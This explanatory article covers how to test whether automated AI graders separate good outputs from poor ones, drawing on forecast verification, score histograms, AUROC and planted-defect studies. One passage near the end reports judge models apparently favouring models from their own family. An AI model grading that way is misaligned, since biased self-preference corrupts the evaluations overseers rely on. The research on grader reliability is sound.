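# Testing whether an automated grader separates good outputs from poor ones: score distributions and calibration

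## What it means for an automated grader to tell good outputs from poor ones

An automated grader assigns a score or verdict to an AI model's output, such as an answer, an essay, a computer program or the full record of a task. Developers rely on graders because models produce far more than people can read and mark. They average the scores to compare models, use them as rewards in training, and pick the best of several candidate answers by score. Each use depends on better outputs receiving higher scores. A grader can fail at this without any visible sign, because it may return a plausible mixture of sevens, eights and nines that has almost nothing to do with the outputs' quality.

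Checking the assumption requires outputs of known quality. An output's known quality is called its gold label. The label can come from experts or from a reliable check, such as a set of software tests, or a researcher can determine it in advance by planting an error in an otherwise correct text. Gold labels may have many levels, but two, good and poor, are enough to explain most of the ideas.

### Kinds of grader

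In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI developer Anthropic defines a grader as "logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance". This covers both a line of code that compares two strings and a large language model that follows a page of instructions. Four kinds of grader are common.

A judge model is a language model that a developer has prompted to grade outputs, often on a scale from 1 to 10. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a question about where statisticians decided to reinforce aircraft in the Second World War. A reply that says only that they chose the areas with the fewest bullet holes might earn 3 points, because it leaves out the reasoning. A reply worth 9 or 10 explains that aircraft hit in those areas often did not return, so nobody could count their holes. Judge models also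 score conduct. In Petri, a tool for auditing how AI models behave, the judge model scores the transcript of a whole interaction from 1 to 10 on each of several dimensions. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, part of the tool's documentation, a high score on most of these dimensions is a bad result, so users have to check first whether a high score is good or bad.

A verifier has the narrower task of deciding whether an output is correct. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a small language model receives a question, the true answer and the answer under test, and replies YES or NO. The researchers use these verdicts as rewards during training and to measure success afterwards. For mathematics and programming, they instead use ordinary software that compares expressions or runs test cases. A single yes or no is a very coarse score, but averaging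 repeated verdicts gives a finer one. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a verifier judges each candidate action of an embodied agent several times. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, so three yeses in four attempts average 0.75, and the agent carries out the action with the highest average.

A reward model is a model that developers train to output a number for use as the reward in training or selection. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual recipe. People or other graders compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better. The reward model then learns to give each answer a reward r such that the rewards predict the choice:

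P(answer 1 is better than answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 0.73, and so do rewards of 102 and 101, because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. A reward on its own therefore has no fixed meaning.

A checklist grader splits quality into separate yes/no checks and combines the answers by a rule. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies checklists for security reports under an all-must-pass rule, where a single No fails the report. Under this rule, if ten checks each wrongly and independently fail 5% of correct outputs, only about 60% of correct outputs pass. Other checklists award points. In *CoCA* (2026), the score is the sum of the points, positive and negative, for all satisfied criteria, divided by the total positive points available, with a floor of zero. Suppose a medical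 answer can earn 3 points for the right dose and 2 for a warning, and loses 2 for an invented reference. An answer with the right dose, no warning and an invented reference scores (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2.

### Discrimination, calibration and severity

Calling a grader "accurate" can refer to at least three properties. Discrimination is how far scores differ between better and worse outputs. Calibration is whether a score, read as a probability, matches the observed frequency of good outputs. For example, about 80% of the outputs that receive 0.8 should be good. Severity is a grader's tendency to score low or high overall, regardless of how it ranks outputs.

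A grader can have any one of these properties without the other two. The table below assumes that half of the outputs are good and that the graders' scores are probabilities.

| Scores that the grader gives | Discrimination | Calibration | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to every good output, 0.3 to every poor one | Perfect | Wrong: every output at 0.7 is good and none at 0.3 is | None: the average score of 0.5 equals the share of good outputs |
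| 0.5 to every output | None | Perfect | None |
| 0.2 to every output | None | Wrong: half of the outputs at 0.2 are good | Strong: the average is far below the share of good outputs |

Discrimination, calibration and severity constrain each other a little. If a grader is perfectly calibrated on a set of outputs, the share of good outputs at each score equals that score. Its average score must then equal the share of good outputs in the whole set, so it cannot also be severe on that set. A grader has both perfect discrimination and perfect calibration only if it gives every good output 1 and every poor output 0.

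Judge models whose scores correlate about equally well with human scores can still differ widely in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judge models scored 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between .47 and .56, but the harshest model scored the same essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. Correlation doesn't measure this gap, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. On a set of English essays, the judge models differed by 15 to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

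Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and ratings, gives severity a term of its own. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fit a model of this kind to the ratings that 17 judge models gave to news summaries on a scale from 1 to 5:

log [ P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c) ] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the grader, δ is how hard it is to score well on a given dimension, such as coherence, and τ is how hard it is to move from rating c to the next one up. A larger ρ lowers the odds of a higher rating equally for every summary, so it doesn't change their order. But separating out severity does not make a grader able to tell good summaries from poor ones. The quality estimates that Cong and colleagues obtained from the judge models had a correlation of only 0.37 with those from human raters.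 The correlation rose to 0.69 when they kept only the larger judge models and the expert raters.

The evidence suggests that a grader's severity depends on its whole set-up, not just the underlying model. When Asgari and colleagues asked three Claude models to rate reports from 1 to 5 and passed only those rated 5, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With a hand-written checklist, each model passed between 95.8% and 100%. With a checklist that a language model had written for the same cases, none passed more than 4.2%, mostly because the checklist required content that was not part of the task. For testing purposes, then, a grader is the model together with its instructions and its rule for combining answers, and earlier test results may no longer apply if any of these changes.

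A higher average score for good outputs is not enough to show that a grader can tell them from poor ones, since scores also vary among outputs of equal quality. The "Ties" part of RewardBench 2 tests this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A reward model does well if every correct answer scores above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. If it strongly prefers "red" to "green", its scores reflect something other than correctness.

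Putting judge models on a shared scale does not make them better at choosing between two outputs. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), which covers voice conversations of AI systems, describes an adjustment that brought the score distributions of different judge models 3 to 10 times closer together. Yet most of those models were no better at picking the more successful of two conversations than the rule "shorter is better", which was right 65.0% of the time for success at the task and 60.4% for how human the speaker seemed. Human agreement was 84.2% and 86.7%, respectively.

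"Calibration" in that title means agreement between graders about the scale, but the word is also used in other ways. *PRECISE* (2026) describes a judge model as having excellent calibration because relevant search results mostly received scores of 0.8 to 1.0 and irrelevant ones 0.4 or less. That pattern shows discrimination, meaning that the scores separate relevant results from irrelevant ones. Calibration in the probability sense would require, for example, that about 80% of the results scored near 0.8 were relevant. Anthropic uses the word more loosely when it advises "calibration with human graders", which means comparing grades with expert judgement and then making corrections.

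Which property matters depends on how the grader is used. Picking the best of several candidates requires a grader that can discriminate among them, and one that is two points too harsh on all of them will still pick the same candidate. If there is a fixed pass mark, the grader's severity matters too. Reporting that an answer has an 80% chance of being right requires a calibrated grader. Meridian Labs similarly advises Petri users to trust differences between runs under one rubric more than the absolute numbers.

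### The joint distribution of score and quality

Weather forecasters faced this mix of properties decades ago. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, proposed starting with the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which is how often each forecast occurs together with each outcome. For a grader, the score s replaces the forecast and the gold label q replaces the observation, so the joint distribution can be written as a table with one row per score and one column per quality. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, note that the joint distribution contains everything relevant to forecast quality except what depends on the order in time.

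The table need not be large. An example in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) has 13 permitted forecasts and two outcomes, which makes 26 cells. Since the cells must add up to 1, 25 numbers determine them all. A grader with a scale from 1 to 10 and two levels of quality needs 19 numbers. Any single summary figure leaves out most of this information and can mislead. One model-written checklist in the experiments of Asgari and colleagues passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. The same checklist has an accuracy of 89% on a set in which 90% of the reports are flawed and 52% on a balanced set.

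Murphy and Winkler split the joint distribution into more readable parts in two ways. With a vertical bar for "given", these are:

p(s, q) = p(q | s) × p(s), the calibration-refinement factorization

p(s, q) = p(s | q) × p(q), the likelihood-base rate factorization

The calibration-refinement version combines the score distribution p(s), which is how often the grader gives each score, with the share of outputs at each score that are good. The likelihood-base rate version combines the base rate, which is the share of good outputs in the whole set, with the conditional score distributions, which are the separate distributions of scores for good and poor outputs.

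A made-up year of rain forecasts from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of specialists in weather forecasting, makes the difference concrete. Forecasters predicted rain on 120 of 365 days, and it rained on 82 of those. It rained on 105 days in all. The share of days with both a rain forecast and rain is 82/365, or about 22%, and both routes lead there:

120/365 × 82/120 = 105/365 × 82/105 = 82/365

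But the conditional parts differ. Of the days with a rain forecast, 68% were wet, while 78% of the wet days had a rain forecast. If a verifier's YES takes the place of the rain forecast and a correct answer takes the place of rain, the 68% measures how far a user can trust a YES, and the 78% is the share of correct answers that the verifier recognises. The first figure also depends on how many answers in the set are correct. If the verifier still gives a YES to 78% of correct answers and 15% of incorrect ones, as in the rain example, but only 10% of the answers are correct, the share of YES verdicts that are right falls from 68% to about 37%.

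Each distribution has its own diagnostics. The assignments below mostly follow Brown, and *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017) makes the same distinction between the two conditional distributions.

| Distribution | Contents | Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| p(s) | Score distribution | Histogram and spread of the scores |
| p(q given s), with p(s) | Frequency of good outputs at each score | Reliability diagram, resolution |
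| p(s given q) | Conditional score distributions | Gap between the average scores of good and poor outputs, AUROC |
| p(s) and p(q) | Score distribution and base rate | Difference between the average score and the share of good outputs, a sign of severity when scores are probabilities |
| p(s, q) | All of the above | Brier score |

A reliability diagram plots the frequency of good outputs against the score, and resolution measures how much that frequency varies across scores. Resolution ignores direction, so a grader that gave 0.1 to every good output and 0.9 to every poor one would have the maximum resolution, because its scores separate the two groups perfectly, though in reverse order. AUROC is the chance that a random good output scores higher than a random poor one, counting ties as half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome,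 with 1 for good and 0 for poor.

Both factorizations are needed because a fault can be obvious in one and hard to see in the other. Brooks and Doswell examined 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City and found that forecasters and their computer guidance tended to predict too small a change from one day to the next. The fault looked much more serious when they grouped the days by the change that occurred than when they grouped them by the forecast. One system predicted changes of about 20 °F or more 21 times, but 42 such changes occurred. A grader that seldom awards a 9 can have the same fault. Nearly every 9 may go to a good output, so the grader looks excellent when outputs are grouped by score, even though most good outputs never receive a 9. A clean separation between the conditional score distributions also doesn't establish calibration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) credits Murphy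 and Winkler with observing that forecasts can discriminate perfectly and still be uncalibrated, as happens with the grader whose scores are 0.7 and 0.3.

### Graders A, B and C

Suppose that three graders score the same 200 outputs on a scale from 1 to 10. According to the gold labels, 100 of the outputs are good and 100 are poor. Grader A and Grader B use only the scores 7, 8 and 9, in these counts:

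| Score | A, good | A, poor | A, all | B, good | B, poor | B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 25 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 8 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 65 | 55 | 120 |
| 9 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Grader C picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random for each output. Each score should appear about 20 times, with roughly half of those on good outputs.

The columns for all outputs are identical for A and B. A developer who received the scores without the gold labels would count 45 sevens, 120 eights and 35 nines from either grader, and could not tell the graders apart from those counts.

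## What a histogram of scores shows when there are no labels

Gold labels take time and expertise to produce, so a developer often has thousands of scores and no independent record of which outputs were good. The developer can still plot the score distribution as a histogram. A few statistics summarise how much the scores vary, but they don't show whether better outputs get higher scores.

### Statistics that need no labels

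Let p(s) be the share of outputs that receive score s. The table gives six statistics for the graders from the running example. Grader C's scores are random, so the table shows typical values for it.

| Statistic | Definition | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score | 7.95 | About 5.5 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance from the mean | 0.63 | About 2.9 |
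| Share at the commonest score | Largest p(s) | 60% | About 13% |
| Levels used | Number of different scores that occur | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Entropy | −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), in bits | 1.37 | About 3.3 |
| Tie rate | Share of all pairs of outputs with equal scores | 44% | About 10% |

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next score. It is zero if a grader always gives the same score and reaches its maximum of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits if all ten scores are equally common. For A and B, the three scores contribute 0.48, 0.44 and 0.44 bits. The tie rate matters because the scores give no basis for choosing between tied outputs. The 120 eights alone account for 7,140 ties among the 19,900 pairs.

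Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) also use percentiles, skewness and kurtosis in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*. Skewness shows which side of the histogram has the longer tail, and kurtosis shows how heavy the tails are. The skewness of A and B is close to zero (0.04) because they have nearly equal numbers of sevens and nines.

Graders A and B both show collapse, meaning most of their scores fall on one or a few values. Collapse at the top of the scale is a ceiling effect, and it usually gives a clearly negative skewness because the only tail extends toward lower scores. Grader C's scores contain no information about quality, but C looks like the best of the three by every measure of spread in the table because it uses the whole scale and rarely gives tied scores.

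Without labels, a histogram can establish whether a grader separates good outputs from poor ones only if every output receives the same score. In that case, the standard deviation and entropy are zero, the tie rate is 100%, and the grader has not distinguished among those outputs.

### Why the histogram does not determine discrimination

The reason lies in how the histogram arises. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, describe a grader's observed score distribution as a weighted average of its conditional score distributions, with the true shares of each quality as the weights. With two levels of quality and a base rate b, this mixture identity is:

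p(s) = b × p(s | good) + (1 − b) × p(s | poor)

It follows from Murphy and Winkler's likelihood-base rate factorization by adding up the cells for good and poor outputs at each score. For a score of 7, the two graders reach the same total in different ways:

Grader A: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.225

Grader B: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225

The histogram contains only the total. To see how little this fixes, let r(s) be the share of good outputs among those with score s. The conditional score distributions are then:

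p(s | good) = r(s) × p(s) / b

p(s | poor) = (1 − r(s)) × p(s) / (1 − b)

Putting these into the mixture identity gives r(s) × p(s) + (1 − r(s)) × p(s), which equals p(s), so any r(s) fits the histogram as long as its average over all the scores equals the base rate. For scores of 7, 8 and 9, r(s) is 0.44, 0.50 and 0.57 for Grader A and 0, 0.54 and 1 for Grader B. A grader with r(s) of 0.50 at every score would have the same histogram but no discrimination. A reversed version of B, with only good outputs at 7 and only poor ones at 9, would also have the same histogram. More unlabeled scores would not help, because this holds even when p(s) and b are known exactly.

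The histogram puts an upper limit on discrimination. With 100 good outputs among the 200, the best possible arrangement gives all 35 nines and 65 of the eights to good outputs, which leaves 55 eights and all 45 sevens for the poor ones. Grader B scores the outputs this way. Of the 10,000 pairs of one good and one poor output, 65 × 55 = 3,575 tie at 8 and count as half, so B's AUROC is 0.82, the highest possible for a grader with this histogram on this set. The reversed version of B has an AUROC of 0.18.

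If C gave each score exactly 20 times, its histogram would be consistent with an AUROC of 1, which would occur if every poor output scored 1 to 5 and every good one scored 6 to 10. But C's expected AUROC is 0.5. A wide spread of scores therefore makes it possible for a grader to separate good outputs from poor ones, but doesn't show that it does.

### Histograms from research-level mathematics

Judge models with very different score histograms can rank outputs about equally well. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested judge models on research-level mathematics in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*. Each of 70 original problems came with one correct solution by an expert and nine solutions by language models, four correct and five wrong. The judges were instructed to give a 10 only to a completely correct and rigorous solution, and a 1 or 2 to a largely incorrect one.

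Two of the judge models were GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, and both used a broad part of the scale. The other two were Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and their scores piled up near 10, especially those of the larger model. Son and colleagues describe this as a ceiling effect and conclude that it reduces discrimination. Their ranking results support this only in part:

| Judge model | Histogram | AUROC | Top-ranked solution is correct | Correct solutions found in the top five |
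|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Broad | 0.71 | 67.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Broad | 0.69 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Strongest peak near 10 | 0.69 | 62.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Peak near 10 | 0.66 | 61.3% | 72.4% |

The Qwen3 models were worse at putting a correct solution first, but with 70 problems, a gap of five percentage points amounts to three or four problems. The model with the strongest peak matched GPT-OSS-20B on AUROC and placed more of the correct solutions in its top five than any other judge model. Son and colleagues attribute this mixed result to overconfident scoring, which lets many correct solutions into the top group but makes the order within it less clear.

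They also found that both Qwen3 models scored 53% of the wrong solutions above the average for the same problem. This is less bad than it sounds, because when most scores are near the top and a few are very low, the low ones pull the average down and most solutions can score above it. Qwen3-235B scored 90% of the correct model-written solutions above the average, far more than the 53% of wrong ones.

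Scoring each solution 64 times with each judge model probably helped too, because an average over many runs can separate two solutions that both usually receive a 10. For example, a solution that gets 10 in every run averages 10, while one that gets 10 in three runs out of four and 8 in the rest averages 9.5. A histogram of single scores would understate how well the grader can rank solutions.

Son and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on the instructions. For the two GPT-OSS models, they replaced the scale from 1 to 10 with a yes/no verdict and again averaged 64 runs. Although a single verdict has only two levels, the rank correlation with the original results was 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.95 for the larger. They did not report the same check for the Qwen3 models.

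AceMath-72B-RM, a reward model in the same experiment, shows the opposite mismatch. It outputs real numbers, which seldom tie, so its tie rate and number of levels would look normal. But its AUROC was 0.21, so wrong solutions usually outscored correct ones. It scored each solution only once, and Son and colleagues attribute the weak results of reward models to their smaller amount of computation. However, scoring only once would normally move an AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it.

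### Consistency and entropy

Another test that needs no labels is to ask a grader the same question in two different wordings. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this with 25 judge models and 880 items. The models decided whether statements were true, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and chose the better of two search results or two responses. The main measure compared how often a model's decision stayed the same across the two wordings with how often it stayed the same when the identical instruction was repeated.

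A judge model that answers YES to everything gets a perfect result on this measure. Repeating the identical instruction doesn't expose it, because its answers really are reproducible. A less extreme case is also misleading. A grader that says YES at random 95% of the time agrees with itself in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, although its answers have nothing to do with the items. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

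κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the random grader, observed and chance agreement are both 0.905, so κ is 0. Chance agreement is nearly the same as the tie rate. A grader that drew its scores at random from the histogram of A and B would repeat its own score about 44% of the time, compared with 10% for C.

Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the entropy of each judge model's decisions on each task and found that no model came close to giving the same answer every time. The lowest entropy was 0.881 bits, for Mistral's Magistral Small when it chose between two responses, which corresponds to a split of about 70 to 30 between the two positions. Each pair appeared in both orders, so each position was correct exactly half the time. A model that chooses one position 70% of the time must therefore be wrong in at least 20% of cases. This minimum error rate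 can be calculated from the histogram and the known base rate, without labels for individual answers.

On coherence, the entropies ranged from 1.03 to 2.08 bits out of a possible 2.32. Thirteen judge models used all five ratings and twelve used four. Despite this spread, only six of the 25 matched the gold label on at least 40% of summaries, and the best matched 45.2%. A grader that always answered 4 would have matched 34.8%. These figures show that a grader's scores can have fairly high entropy and still be inaccurate. They don't prove that the judge models ordered the summaries badly, because exact matching on a five-point scale counts a near miss the same as any other error.

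Some of the spread was random. One DeepSeek model gave the same summary the same coherence rating under the same instruction only 63% of the time.

Consistency and entropy each miss a fault that the other detects. The grader that always says YES has perfect consistency but zero entropy, while Grader C has high entropy but poor consistency. A grader can also do well on both measures without separating good responses from poor ones. For example, a rule that always picks the longer of two responses gives the same answer whatever the wording. Because every pair appears in both orders, the rule also picks each position about equally often, so its entropy is close to the maximum of 1 bit. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that this rule agreed with human preferences in 50.8% of cases.

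### Ranking AI models from their histograms

A developer who compares several AI models has a separate histogram for each. Vossler and colleagues studied whether these histograms are enough to rank the models by true quality. Their theorems assume unlimited answers from each model, which removes chance variation and leaves only uncertainty about the grader.

With two score levels, the answer is yes under two assumptions. The first is constancy: the grader treats answers of equal quality alike, whichever model wrote them, so its conditional score distributions are the same for all models. The second is that a correct answer is more likely than an incorrect one to receive a YES. Let t be the chance of a YES for a correct answer, f the chance for an incorrect one, and π the share of a model's answers that are correct. Then:

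share of YES verdicts = f + π × (t − f)

Since t is greater than f, a model with more correct answers always receives more YES verdicts, even if the grader is poor. Suppose the grader gives a YES to 60% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones. A model that is correct 80% of the time gets a YES for 58% of its answers, and a model that is correct 40% of the time gets a YES for 54%. The models are ranked correctly, but a gap of 40 percentage points in accuracy becomes a gap of 4 points in YES verdicts. The developer would need about 1,200 answers from each model for that smaller gap to equal two standard errors.

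The theorem recovers the order of the models, but it doesn't measure the grader's discrimination. A perfect verifier would produce the same 58% and 54% for models that are correct 58% and 54% of the time. The theorem also assumes that t is greater than f, which is itself a claim about discrimination that the histograms cannot confirm. If constancy holds, a difference between the histograms shows that t and f are unequal, but not which is larger.

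Constancy is a demanding assumption because a grader may treat outputs from different sources differently. In the mathematics experiment, GPT-OSS-120B gave correct solutions a higher average score than wrong ones on 81% of problems, but it scored the expert's correct solution above the average wrong one on only 49%. Son and colleagues suggest that the experts' brief style counted against them. Judge models may also favour models from their own family. In a test of conversations reported by Vossler and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its top score 48 times to an older Claude model and 40 times to GPT-4, while GPT-4o mini gave its top score 50 times to each. They read this as a sign of self-preference. Their theorem still holds for two levels if the grader is inconsistent only when it judges itself, but it then requires at least two judge models and four models to rank.

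With three or more levels, the same assumptions are no longer enough in general. An example with made-up numbers shows why. Models X and Y each give 100 answers, and a grader scores them from 1 to 3:

| | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, observed | 10 | 80 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Y, observed | 30 | 50 | 20 | 1.9 |
| X, true quality if the grader is reluctant to give a 3 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 2.2 |
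| Y, true quality if the grader is reluctant to give a 3 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 2.3 |

If the grader is perfect, the observed scores are the true ones and X is better. But the grader might score every 1 and 2 correctly and give a 3 to only a third of the answers that deserve it, with the rest getting a 2. Y's 60 excellent answers would then produce 20 threes and 40 extra twos, which matches its observed row, and Y would be better. Both graders apply the same rule to X and Y, and both give the lowest score only to the worst answers. The histograms can't show which explanation is correct.

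Such a reversal cannot happen with two levels, because a single number describes each model and the grader's errors only shift and compress those numbers. With three levels, one model can have both more bad answers and more excellent ones than another, so their order depends on how many of each the grader misses. The theorem shows only that some rankings cannot be recovered. If one model receives mostly ones and another mostly threes, their order is clear under almost any plausible grader.

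Vossler and colleagues then varied their assumptions about the judge models to see how much this matters in practice. When they relaxed the constancy assumption, the rankings hardly changed on three of five benchmarks, with correlations above 0.95 between the original and new rankings. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, which contains competition problems on which the models had similar score distributions, and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, which contains multiple-choice questions on professional subjects.

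Ignoring uncertainty about the grader led to false confidence in the models' ranks. Standard 95% intervals, calculated by resampling the questions, contained the true rank for only 56% of models on the science benchmark GPQA and 37% on Omni-MATH. Intervals that also allowed for errors by the judge models contained it for 89% on GPQA and 74% on Omni-MATH.

In the same experiments, some versions of a statistical model failed when estimating the conditional score distributions without labels. On MMLU Pro, a version that did not require scores to rise with quality produced a reversed grader, estimating that incorrect answers had an 84% chance of the verdict "correct" and correct answers only 63%. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.89 with the truth. On GPQA, another version made the two conditional distributions nearly identical to the overall histogram. These solutions correspond to the reversed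 and constant r(s) in the derivation above. The version that worked assumed that better answers tend to receive higher scores.

### What can cause a peak

A tall peak in a histogram has at least four possible explanations, and several may apply. Each would lead to a different result when the developer collects more evidence.

| Explanation | Further observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
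| The outputs are of equal quality | Experts also give them nearly equal marks, and the grader's scores spread out on a more varied set |
| The scale is too coarse | Outputs with the same score differ in quality, and a finer score from the same grader puts them in the right order |
| The grader is lenient | Its scores are well above the experts' marks for good and poor outputs alike, but poor outputs still score lower |
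| The grader is insensitive to quality | Outputs that clearly differ in quality have the same score distribution, even with a finer score |

Li and colleagues asked Google's Gemini Pro to score 246 articles on information systems from 1 to 10, and concluded that such grading is prone to poor discrimination. All of the articles had passed review at three leading journals, so a narrow peak in their scores could mean either that the grader misses real differences in quality or that there are few to find. An expert ranking of the articles, or scores for a group of rejected manuscripts, would help to show which is true.

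A coarse scale often occurs together with what Li and colleagues call shrinkage, where the grader compresses the full range of quality into a narrow part of the scale. Suppose that true quality runs from 1 to 10 and the grader maps it evenly onto 7 to 9. Two articles that differ by 2 points in quality would differ by 0.44 points in score. Their order is preserved, but rounding to whole numbers can erase it. For example, articles with a true quality of 4 and 6 would both receive an 8. Asking for scores in steps of 0.1 could reveal the difference. If the grader is insensitive to quality, finer steps add decimal places, but the scores still don't follow quality.

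Leniency is easiest to recognise when the base rate is known. It is the most likely reason that the Qwen3 scores in the mathematics experiment clustered near 10, a score meant for complete and rigorous solutions. Half of the solutions were wrong, so the clustering can't be explained by equal quality. The judge models also had AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.69, so they weren't completely insensitive to quality. The scores were probably too crowded near the top of the scale for a single run to separate the best solutions reliably.

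For Graders A and B, the gold labels rule out equal quality as the explanation, because half of the 200 outputs are good and half are poor. We cannot tell from the histogram which of the other three explanations is correct.

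## Comparing the scores of outputs known to be good and poor

With gold labels, a developer can draw one histogram for the good outputs and another for the poor ones. Grader B never gives a good output a 7 or a poor output a 9, while Grader A's three scores are distributed almost the same way in both groups. Several standard measures quantify how well a grader separates the two groups, but errors in the gold labels affect all of them.

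### Where the gold labels come from

Labels from sources cheaper than experts may be wrong in the cases that matter most. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that crowdworkers and judge models both had difficulty identifying poor long-form texts, though the models did better overall. Poor texts are also becoming rarer, so a random sample may contain too few to test a grader.

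Random labelling errors make a grader look worse than it is. Suppose that a fraction e of the outputs labelled good are really poor, that the same fraction of those labelled poor are really good, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with the scores. Then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With 10% wrong labels, Grader B's measured AUROC would fall from 0.82 to 0.76, and a perfect grader's from 1.00 to 0.90. But if the labellers and the grader share errors, for example because both prefer long answers, the grader looks better than it is.

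A scale with more levels doesn't always give more information. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) defines nine levels of seriousness for errors in language models' answers, but only six were reliably distinguishable in a pilot study with human ratings.

Automatic checks can be wrong too. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 267 tasks for AI agents in *VerifierBench*, along with the programs that check solutions to them. They dropped 45 tasks because of faults in the source materials. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Their audit also checks that the labelled cases expose three faulty verifiers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. The same check would suit any labelled set.

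Preference data are plentiful, but a preference label records only which of two answers the labeler liked more. Both answers may be good, or both poor, so a grader that gives rejected answers a high average score is not necessarily wrong. The labels also reflect the tastes of the labeler, which is often another language model.

A developer can also construct answers of known quality. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) pairs correct answers from existing datasets with flawed answers written by GPT-4o. A separate GPT-4o call rated the subtlety of each flaw from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated any answer rated below 4 up to three times, but 431 of the 2,092 items (20.6%) stayed below 4. The ratings were also a weak predictor of which items were hard for the seven judge models being tested (rank correlation −0.115).

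If the good and poor answers have different authors, a grader may separate them by style alone. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* reduces this risk for its multiple-choice questions by having GPT-4o expand the correct answers too. Another version of the set doubles the length of the flawed answers, which would expose a grader that prefers longer text.

Planting a defect in a good output keeps the author, topic and most of the wording the same. But the original may not have been good, and the defect may not spoil it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) assumes that the responses of OpenAI's o3 model were valid before the researchers corrupted them. The researchers checked some of the corrupted versions by hand and confirmed that 92.2% of 64 responses to hard prompts were now invalid.

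Planted defects may also be unlike the failures that occur in practice. *GAUGE* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a customer-service agent in 12 configurations of known quality. The bad configurations had faults such as a step limit that cut the agent off before it could act. A check of whether the agent had finished normally tracked these failures well, with a correlation of 0.87. But among the natural failures of agents from six providers, 96.5% had ended normally, so the check no longer worked. A grader that detects only unfinished work would therefore do well on the planted set but badly in use.

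### Experiments with planted defects

An experiment of this kind needs harmless edits as well as harmful ones, because a grader may lower its score after any change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) used both, making single changes to 134 programs that a programming contest had accepted. The table lists the defects from the hardest to notice to the easiest, followed by the harmless edits.

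| Change to the program | Versions |
|---|---|
| Store a large whole number in a smaller type, which fails only for very large values | 97 |
| Swap "less than" and "less than or equal to" at a boundary | 91 |
| End a loop one step early | 71 |
| Replace an addition with a subtraction | 89 |
| Harmless: add a comment | 134 |
| Harmless: write a loop's counting step in an equivalent form | 73 |

Four judge models then estimated the probability that the contest would accept each version. The main analysis included only cases where the judge model had given the original program a probability of at least 0.5, because if it had already misjudged the original, its score for the edited version should not count for or against it.

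Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.84 at separating defective versions from harmless ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75. On the contest's real submissions, Claude's AUROC was 0.70 and Gemini's was 0.77, though the 95% intervals overlapped. Noticing a single fault in a nearly correct program is therefore a different skill from ranking programs that vary in many ways.

DeepSeek's model was by far the best on real submissions, with an AUROC of 0.92, but its score fell by more than 0.05 after 27 of 180 harmless edits. Claude's score fell that much after only 1 of 129. Without the harmless edits, these false alarms would have gone unnoticed, and a grader that lowers its score after any edit would have looked sensitive to defects. Some of the planted defects may also have been harmless, since 35 of the 348 were in conditions where the change might not affect what the program does.

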